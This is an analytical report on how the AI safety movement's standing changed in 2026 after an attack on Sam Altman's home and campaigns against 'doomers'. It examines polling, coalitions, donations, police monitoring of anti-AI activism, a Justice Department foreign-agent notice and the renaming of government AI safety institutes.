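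Both sides accept that Anthropic is racing, but they disagree about whether a careful company in the race makes the race safer. No list of good or bad deeds can settle that. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, had expressed the doubt in a survey two years before. He said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong.

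The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. But a bill the company later drafted for Congress would have overridden a good deal of state law, and Mowshowitz thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Overall, he judges that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the danger requires. The slogan "not a safe AI company" leaves out the possibility that the company is the best available option.

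Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion from investors, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures. It may have had more effect on how reporters describe Anthropic, but a week was too short to tell.

### What the policing has cost

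The movement could lose allies inside Anthropic because of the statement on the company. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies publicly asked for tools to slow AI development deliberately, and 533 of them worked at Anthropic. These employees are among the people best placed to slow it. The statement's signers criticised the company and not its staff, but an engineer who joined because of its promises could easily take the criticism personally. If campaigners start treating a job there as proof of bad faith, they will also find it harder to cite people like Evan Hubinger, whose warnings are taken seriously because he works at Anthropic.

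People inside AI safety have also given their opponents an argument. In October, Alexander defended AI safety against the charge that its warnings are marketing. A month later, many of the movement's leaders said that its best-known company used safety to attract investors. They meant that the danger is real and the branding is misleading, but a reader who sees only the headline may conclude that the danger is fake too.

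Effective altruism (EA) lost some supporters' loyalty more quietly. One commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, who had joined PauseAI, was angry at friends who abandoned their shared work after FTX and helped the movement's enemies destroy its reputation. The commenter still defends EA's principles when asked but identifies with EA less, partly because so much of the community is hostile to public campaigning. If people like this drift away, those who remain are more likely to be cautious.

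The most dangerous effect of protecting a movement's image is that people may keep quiet about warning signs. After FTX collapsed, one objection to rebranding EA was that concern for its image may already have kept people with doubts about Bankman-Fried from speaking up. That was only a suspicion, but the incentive to stay quiet is real, and it applies to violence as well. A moderator who reports an alarming message creates a record that the sender was on the group's server. The alarm over Kirchner was probably the first thing many people heard about Stop AI. Another group that saw this might ban a similarly alarming member and tell nobody.

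## Polls, alliances and donations: the measurable costs

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI before and after either the attack on Altman's home or the September campaign against "doomers", and none found a clear fall in concern. If either event had badly damaged the AI safety cause, Americans should have become less worried about AI or less keen to regulate it.

### Concern before and after

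Quinnipiac University's polls fit the dates best. It surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026, less than three weeks before the attack. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In a second poll, released on 30 September and also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figure was 53%.

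The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar one, the margin on the change between them is

$$\sqrt{3.3^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 4.7$$

The share expecting more harm could therefore have fallen by almost seven points or risen by almost three. This range rules out a collapse but not a modest effect in either direction.

Gallup asked a similar question between 4 and 11 May, about a month after the attack. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* adds that people had become less willing to trust businesses to use it responsibly. In late June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share has barely moved since 2023.

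YouGov has been asking about extinction itself for longer. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults polled were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 liberals had become far more worried, while conservatives had not.

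| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | Nearly 40%, May 2026 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50%, 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
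| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

YouGov's respondents sign up to take surveys, and panels of that kind can give badly biased results. Roser (2026) excluded them for this reason when comparing five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. But a bias matters less for a trend if it stays the same from year to year, and a 19-point rise on one side with no rise on the other is hard to dismiss.

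This gap is the best sign in the polls that the labels may have done some harm. Opponents have aimed "doomer" and "effective altruist" largely at a Republican audience, and conservatives are the group whose concern did not grow. But the timing weakens this evidence. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were already "very concerned" about AI. Six months later, in the week after Trump's posts about a "hoax", 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differ, so the gaps of 21 and 24 points are only roughly comparable, but most of the division seems to predate either event.

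Earlier labelling could still have helped cause it, since Sacks was writing about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025. Trump's alliance with AI investors could also have contributed, since it gave liberals a new reason to distrust AI and conservatives a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

Even so, the President's party did not follow him very far. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, ten days after he posted. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. Only 8% of all adults thought development was too slow.

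Support for regulation also seems to have held up, though it is harder to track over time. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In September, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The two questions were worded too differently for the rise from 74% to 86% to be meaningful. Between those polls, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Its title takes a side, but its result is in line with Quinnipiac's.

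### Why a flat line proves little

If the attack and the labels together lowered concern by five points and other news raised it by five, Quinnipiac's figure would be unchanged despite the damage.

A poll taken in March and repeated in September measures the combined effect of other news and an existing rise in concern. The other news included the Hugging Face attack in July, and Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay in September. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that the issue gained more public attention in one week of September than in the previous year. Concern was also rising before these events, as YouGov (2025) had recorded an increase from March 2025 in the share of people worried about extinction.

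To isolate the attack's effect on opinion, a pollster would need to compare people who had heard of it with otherwise similar people who had not, or use a survey that happened to be running on 10 April. When a survey is running during an event, political scientists compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after, because other things have less time to change opinions in a few days.

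### Concern about AI and trust in the people warning about it

These questions are about AI, not about PauseAI, "doomers" or effective altruism. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, even though Amodei, Altman and Musk had all just called for slower development. Many people evidently agree with a warning but distrust the people giving it, so the 73% are not necessarily on the movement's side.

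The public might trust campaigners more than those leaders, who sell the product they warn about. But it might also trust campaigners less, because most people have never heard of them. The political parties are much better known, and 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither could be trusted to handle AI well.

The public's fears also differ from the movement's. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their worries about AI.

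*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken seven weeks after the attack. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, only about 2% both expected it and named AI. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters, so expecting extinction seems to have almost no effect on how people rank the issue.

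So the movement has broad agreement but few committed voters. A hostile label could discourage people who agree with it from joining, donating or calling a senator, without changing any figure in the table.

PauseAI's central demand is a minority position, but it has more support than its reputation suggests. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of AI development, 30% of respondents chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

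### Allies who leave out the name

By April 2026, Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck had endorsed a shared declaration of priorities for AI policy, as had labour unions and a conservative think tank, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute said AI was the only issue on which the four men were "fighting for the same thing".

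Two of the priorities, "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", mention neither AI safety nor extinction. Humans First, the group that organises Trump supporters, has also chosen a name without "safety" in it. These partners have adopted some of the movement's policies but not its name.

Groups such as unions may be avoiding an embarrassing label. But a union worried about layoffs has no particular reason to call them a safety problem, and would probably have chosen other words even if nobody had ever used "doomer" as an insult. The word "safety" itself does not seem to put people off, given how many want safety standards.

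Messages about AI risk also work better when they start with problems other than catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to such messages. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one story that worked with men and women of both ideologies. It began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would respond this way, but the declaration's drafters had a good reason to choose broad language even if there was no stigma.

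The alliance survived the firebombing, at least at first. Bannon signed the Humans First letter in May, a month after commentators had begun tying the suspect to PauseAI. The effect of September's events is harder to judge. A Republican who signs such a letter now contradicts a president who has spoken of "Treasonists", and a declaration from the spring can't show how many would still sign.

Online video gives a rough idea of how much the movement gains from allies outside it. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow*, which drew 1.8 million. Green says he leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The AI safety label had not become toxic enough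 to frighten off people like him by April, but if it did, ControlAI would lose nearly all of its audience on YouTube.

### The rift with AI ethics

The movement had failed to win over one group of natural partners long before anyone attacked Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but researchers who study present harms such as biased software objected that it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage companies were already doing.

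Bristow and colleagues think the disagreement arguably stems partly from a factual question about how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think it likely see work on bias as futile when a catastrophe is coming. People who think it close to impossible see money and talented students going to an imaginary problem. They complain that the other side is better funded and has "hijacked" the conversation, though some in AI safety dispute that the funding is so unequal. The two sides would still have different priorities if they agreed on the odds. AI safety researchers mostly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers prioritize the people who already bear most of the harm.

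Labels then made an honest disagreement harder to discuss. Some ethics researchers called the fear of extinction a fetish or a pseudo-religion, and the label TESCREAL let them reject a person's argument by tracing it to a suspect philosophy. Some in AI safety dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues". Even neutral-sounding names cause offence. If "safety" refers only to extinction, a wrongful arrest caused by faulty facial recognition is apparently not a safety problem. Calling it "near-term" suggests that people who care about it are short-sighted.

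This is a coalition problem because the two sides support many of the same regulations. Both think companies take too little responsibility, and both blame competitive pressure. Bristow and colleagues borrow the idea of a "surprising validator", someone whose support carries weight because it is unexpected. A scholar of racial bias who backed a rule on dangerous AI models would be one, but only if colleagues did not treat that support as defecting to the other side.

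The evidence is mixed on whether the rift has since narrowed. Émile Torres and Nate Soares both signed the November statement against Anthropic, but they both distrust the company, and agreeing on that is easier than agreeing on a law. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, was gloomier. She told the Inquirer in April that the money going to AI safety and its opponents had polarised the field, so policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while civil rights get too little attention. On her account, the fight over the label also hurts people who never called their work AI safety.

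The fringe cases explain little of this quarrel, which was already bitter in 2023, before the killings of January 2025 made the Zizians notorious and before Stop AI existed.

### What happened to donations in the civil rights movement

*Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the best-known study of how radicals affect a movement's donations, found that moderate organisations received more money as the radical black movement emerged. They did so even though donors can abandon an embarrassing cause faster than voters can. The study, by the sociologist Herbert Haines, examined the outside income of American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Haines later coined the term "radical flank effect", and argued in a subsequent book that militants created crises which the authorities tried to settle by making concessions to moderates.

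Nearly half of the income data behind his figures was missing or estimated, because the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organisation, and the Congress of Racial Equality would not disclose their full accounts. For example, an apparent rise in total income from $10 million to $12 million would disappear if half of the later figure were an estimate and that estimate were $2 million too high. An error of that size would not erase a several-fold increase, so the gaps matter more for year-to-year changes than for the direction over 14 years.

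The cause of the increase is less certain. In the same years, moderates led famous marches, appeared often on television and helped to win the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act. Donors like to support organisations that are winning, so they might have increased their giving even without the radicals, and Haines had no way to test this.

His explanation also applies poorly to AI. A company alarmed by riots in its city could hope to bring calm by supporting moderate black leaders, but nobody can expect to prevent the next firebombing by funding an institute that tests AI models. Scholars have also suggested that radicals are more likely to hurt moderates when the issue is polarised and a strong opponent can present the radicals as typical. Both conditions largely hold in American AI politics in 2026.

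### Who pays for AI safety

PauseAI is the first place to look for a loss of donations, but it has little money to lose. It says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023. The Future of Life Institute has planned to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety media, which would reach $600,000 in six months. Stop AI had some money, since Kirchner allegedly assaulted a colleague over access to it, but how much is unclear.

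The policy and research institutes are far richer and depend on very few people. Coefficient Giving's $530 million came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. The Inquirer names Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, as another of the movement's most influential donors. Because so few people decide, public opinion is a poor guide to how a scandal will affect donations. A label that annoyed one billionaire could cost the institutes far more than one that repelled half the country.

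The movement's clearest financial loss came from the crimes of a donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, and protesters had no part in it. In 2022, before his exchange collapsed, the FTX Future Fund gave out $130 million, over 200 times what PauseAI has ever spent.

It is still unclear whether any funder changed course because of the attack. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, did not mention that support when it condemned the violence. American charities that use a calendar-year accounting period have until May 2027 to file their 2026 tax returns, so if a grant ended last summer without an announcement, that might not become public for some time.

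Heartland's corporate donors, who had customers to consider, left within weeks of its billboard. Moskovitz and Tallinn can ignore bad publicity, but they have become targets themselves because their early investments in Anthropic let opponents describe their giving as self-interest. When the Inquirer asked for comment, Coefficient Giving declined and Tallinn did not respond, which could reflect caution or just the way wealthy people usually deal with reporters.

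Political donations show effects sooner, and they favored the movement. PACs that support AI safety had become a major source of campaign funds by October 2026, despite nearly a year of attacks on the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Some donors may even have given because of the attacks, as Heartland's donors seem to have done after its billboard.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and two of the movement's most important donors were among the company's early investors. If grants to moderate institutes rise next year, the rise would look like Haines's result, and somebody will probably cite it as proof that radicals help, but it may be due to Anthropic's share price.

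## Government records: officials' trust and the extremism label

Police analysts in Philadelphia were collecting hostile posts about AI data centres four months before the attack on Altman's home. In a bulletin that appears to date from 4 December 2025, they told other law enforcement agencies that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres. The analysts worked at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a "fusion centre" inside the city's police department. Fusion centres, which spread across the United States after September 2001, share intelligence among local, state and federal agencies.

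### What police analysts wrote

The Intercept published the bulletin in June 2026 with an article by Sledge and Biddle (2026), *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. About three of the bulletin's 13 pages concerned data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media* (2026). The Inquirer could not independently verify the document, but a police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, did not dispute it.

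The analysts relied on news articles, a journal article and federal reports about public posts. They had seen people online talk about wanting to "burn down" data centres or visit them carrying explosives. They had "medium confidence" in the threat but said they had no specific information about a plan to attack any site near Philadelphia.

Some of their other examples were much weaker, such as a Facebook meme and references to the war on thinking machines in *Dune*. Moreno-Gama reportedly took his username on PauseAI's server from the same novels, so an analyst could now argue that the reference deserved attention. But a clue that fits one suspect may also fit thousands of harmless people. Suppose a million people post about data centres, five of them are planning violence, and a search flags 80% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else. The share of flagged people who are plotters is

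$$\frac{0.8 \times 5}{0.8 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 999{,}995} \approx 0.0004$$

In this invented example, police would have to check about 10,000 people to find four plotters. If they flagged only people who wrote about taking explosives to a site, they might miss half of the plotters but would flag just one in 100,000 other people. About one flagged person in five would be a plotter. This is why specific threats are worth an officer's time and jokes about robots usually aren't.

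The bulletin's treatment of protest is the hardest part to defend. Sledge and Biddle report that the analysts called "disruptive First Amendment activity" an "indicator" of risk from violent extremists, though the First Amendment protects lawful speech and assembly. Gripp said such assessments were not meant to treat protected speech as criminal, but he would not discuss the bulletin or say whether the monitoring continued. The word "admit" in the headline therefore overstates what he said.

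Other agencies used similar labels. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports that WIRED obtained from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, in which officials wrote of "anti-technology extremists". According to Tom's Hardware, analysts in New York predicted that AI could lead to "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". Attack of the Fanboy reports that the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism" does not appear in any public Homeland Security or FBI guide to extremism, so it is safer to call it a working label among analysts than an official federal category.

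The working label applies to many people. Attack of the Fanboy adds that fusion centres were watching lawful events, including protests against data centres and the "Tesla Takedown" demonstrations over Elon Musk's role in government. People protesting against Tesla may have no opinion about superintelligence. PauseAI's rules and disavowals can help a reporter find out whether an attacker belonged to the group, but they are little use against a label based on hostility to technology rather than membership in a group.

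By November 2026 there was another label, "Eco-Nihilist/Anti-Human Extremism." Boguslaw and Klippenstein (2026), in *New "Terrorist" Threat*, wrote that officials now regarded pessimism as terrorism, and listed "doomers" among the targets. The definition they quote is narrower, combining extreme environmental beliefs with the view that humanity is fundamentally harmful to the planet. People who campaign against human extinction don't fit that definition, though a hurried analyst who knew them only as "doomers" might think they did.

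### Whether the police should be watching

The case for monitoring became much stronger in April 2026. Somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson, and four days later Altman's home was firebombed. Moreno-Gama allegedly carried a list of addresses that also included those of board members and investors. An officer trained to look for jihadists or white supremacists might not have noticed either threat, and a councillor who votes for a data centre doesn't have a technology company's security staff.

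Future attackers may not resemble earlier ones either. A worker who has lost a job to AI, or a researcher horrified by an employer's plans, could know a building and its computer systems well without belonging to any group. The Earth Liberation Front's arsonists set fires for years before police caught them, which is a reason to start looking early. Extremism researchers have also taken an interest, as in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026). Stop AI itself contacted the police about Sam Kirchner, which would have been pointless if the police were not prepared to listen.

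Civil-liberties lawyers answer that police have often used such powers against lawful dissent. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, told the Inquirer that the bulletin was "just another effort by law enforcement to demonize community opposition". In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. The FBI also used to file civil disobedience under "Acts of Terrorism".

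The public also has few ways to check what agencies do with the information. The Steady State's *Lawsuit Seeks DHS Records on Tracking of Americans’ First Amendment Activity* (2026) announced that former national security officials had sued for records on how Homeland Security collects number plates and biometric data at demonstrations. They had received no documents when they sued. Their case concerns protest in general, not AI.

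In NSPM-7, a 2025 presidential memorandum, Trump names anti-American, anti-Christian and anti-capitalist beliefs as common threads in political violence, which is not the same as ordering agents to pursue everyone who holds them. Hedges (2026), in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, goes further than the memorandum. Introducing an interview with Daniel Boguslaw, the reporter who obtained the 1,000 pages, Hedges said that it directs the Justice Department to target anyone with those beliefs. The law firm Holtzman Vogel, in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, describes it as a strategy for investigating groups involved in promoting political violence. Hedges still has reason to worry about how agents will read the memorandum, because it links those beliefs to violence.

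Boguslaw complains more specifically that analysts' lists of suspicious activities include things peaceful protesters do. He also objects that fusion centres let companies work with the police under "the cloak of the state". An AI company has good reason to tell police about a threat to its staff, but it also has a commercial interest in what police think of its critics. An outsider cannot easily tell which interest prompted a given report.

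Broad monitoring could also make violence more likely. People are more likely to turn to violence when they think they have no lawful way left to be heard, and a resident who learns that police recorded her speech at a planning meeting may conclude that such meetings are now closed to her. Nobody has tested this argument on opponents of AI, but it gives police a practical reason to monitor only threats. Other protesters are often the people best placed to report a violent acquaintance, and they may be less willing to do so if police monitor them too.

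### The foreign-agent notice

On 16 September 2026, the Justice Department published a notice on unregistered foreign agents. Two days earlier, Trump had written that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, concluded that the department was threatening AI's opponents. He quotes the notice's warning of criminal liability for people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", including at public demonstrations, but acknowledges that it does not identify any particular protests.

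The law is narrower than that phrase suggests. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains the two statutes involved:

- The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to register and disclose it. A foreign company or private individual can be a principal, as well as a government.
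- Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to act as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors generally use it for conduct that resembles spying.

Both laws apply only to someone who has a relationship with a foreign party. Under section 951, the person must have agreed to act under a foreign government's direction or control, while FARA also covers acting at a foreign principal's request. A woman who opposes a data centre because of the noise isn't China's agent, even if her opposition pleases Chinese officials. Klippenstein writes as if anyone whose protest advances a foreign power's goals had to notify the government. A frightened reader might understand the notice that way, but the statutes don't require it.

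It is uncertain whether officials had AI in mind. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) treats the same notice as an attack on people protesting the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. The passages that Wiley's lawyers quote do not mention AI. Even so, Aaron and Hickey's *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026) describes the announcement as unusual, and its timing gave several groups reason to think it was about them.

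Klippenstein's best evidence is a pair of letters from Congress. In June, Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party" that he said was trying to turn Americans against data centres. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits. Cotton complained that nobody in the network had been charged under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Days earlier, Brett Guthrie and other House Republicans had asked the FBI director for a briefing on the same subject. Guthrie was more careful, saying that Chinese-backed groups "may be attempting" to influence decisions.

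If Singham's groups took instructions from Beijing, FARA exists to expose that. But those instructions would not be evidence against residents who had never heard of him, just as Soviet interest in the Freeze campaign did not make its supporters Soviet agents. Cotton was writing about data centres, not research on extinction, so AI safety groups come under suspicion here mainly when someone treats the two as the same, as Garry's List did.

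The notice suggested a change of policy. In February 2025 the attorney general had told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling espionage. According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), most public enforcement that year continued older cases, such as the prosecution of Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors whom the department accused of working for China. In May 2026 prosecutors won a conviction against David Rivera, a former congressman, over a secret lobbying campaign. Both cases rested on an alleged relationship with a foreign principal, which makes them very different from a protest outside a building site. Wiley's lawyers thought the notice might mean more enforcement soon. Fear of legal bills could deter a small campaign group long before any charge.

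### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Officials who make AI policy had begun avoiding the movement's name more than a year before the attack on Altman. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse images, not on bias or freedom of speech. That week, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

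The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that the new centre would not hold innovators back. It would still test whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons.

Neither government blamed extremists or effective altruists. The Zizian killings of January 2025 were in the news when Kyle made his announcement, but nothing suggests they influenced him. "Safety" had become associated with other things ministers disliked, including content moderation, which American conservatives call censorship. In Britain, the change hurt people who study bias more than those who study catastrophe. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and in July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million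 fund for research on alignment, one of the movement's oldest concerns.

### Meetings, evidence and proposals

An official who distrusts a group can refuse to meet it, ignore its evidence or reject its proposals. The record on AI safety differs for each of these.

Labels seem to matter most in determining who gets a meeting. In the clearest case, a White House official recalled advice against letting Dario Amodei see the president because he was "a little too weird". Refusals are hard to study, however, because officials who stop returning calls rarely explain why.

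The movement's presence in Congress has survived one such controversy. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer legislators towards remote dangers and towards licensing rules that suited the largest companies. Horizon denied directing the fellows' work and continued to place them in the following years. The report may have made some offices more cautious, and it gave opponents a story they could repeat. The criticism had a sound basis, because legislators should know who pays the people drafting their briefings, whatever those people believe.

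A similar dispute arose over a government job. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, partly because of his ties to effective altruism. The Commerce Department nonetheless announced the next month that he would be head of AI safety at NIST's new U.S. AI Safety Institute.

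Legislators have had better reasons to doubt the movement's evidence. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside work on AI safety. They complained that research in the field often lacked proper evidence and peer review. Safety groups can do little about being called a cult, but they can answer this criticism by publishing their methods.

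Technical trust can survive a campaign of abuse, as it did for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Johnston found a burst of attacks on METR in September 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. In November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The companies may have planned this before the attacks began, and they gain credibility from an outside tester. Their decisions don't show whether the White House trusts METR, but a regulator who wants to know what happens inside these companies will now find it harder to do without METR's reports.

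Publicly, the label has mattered least to the fate of proposals. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored it, and opponents had attacked it as the work of doomers. Newsom said he objected because the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which suggests that SB 1047's text was a bigger obstacle than the movement's reputation.

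In November 2025, David Sacks wrote of the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The next month, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and a few days later New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an amended version of Alex Bores's RAISE Act. Hochul had negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, so the sponsors of both laws got them enacted by asking for less.

These decisions came before the attack on Altman's home, so they cannot show how it affected the movement's proposals. Cotton and Guthrie wrote after it, but gave China as their reason for acting. A legislator who voted against a safety bill because of a firebomber might also cite a more respectable reason, such as cost or competition with China. Researchers would therefore learn more from calendars and correspondence than from speeches. They could check whether an office that met with PauseAI or a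 policy institute before 10 April 2026 did so again afterwards, and compare that with how often it met with other groups.
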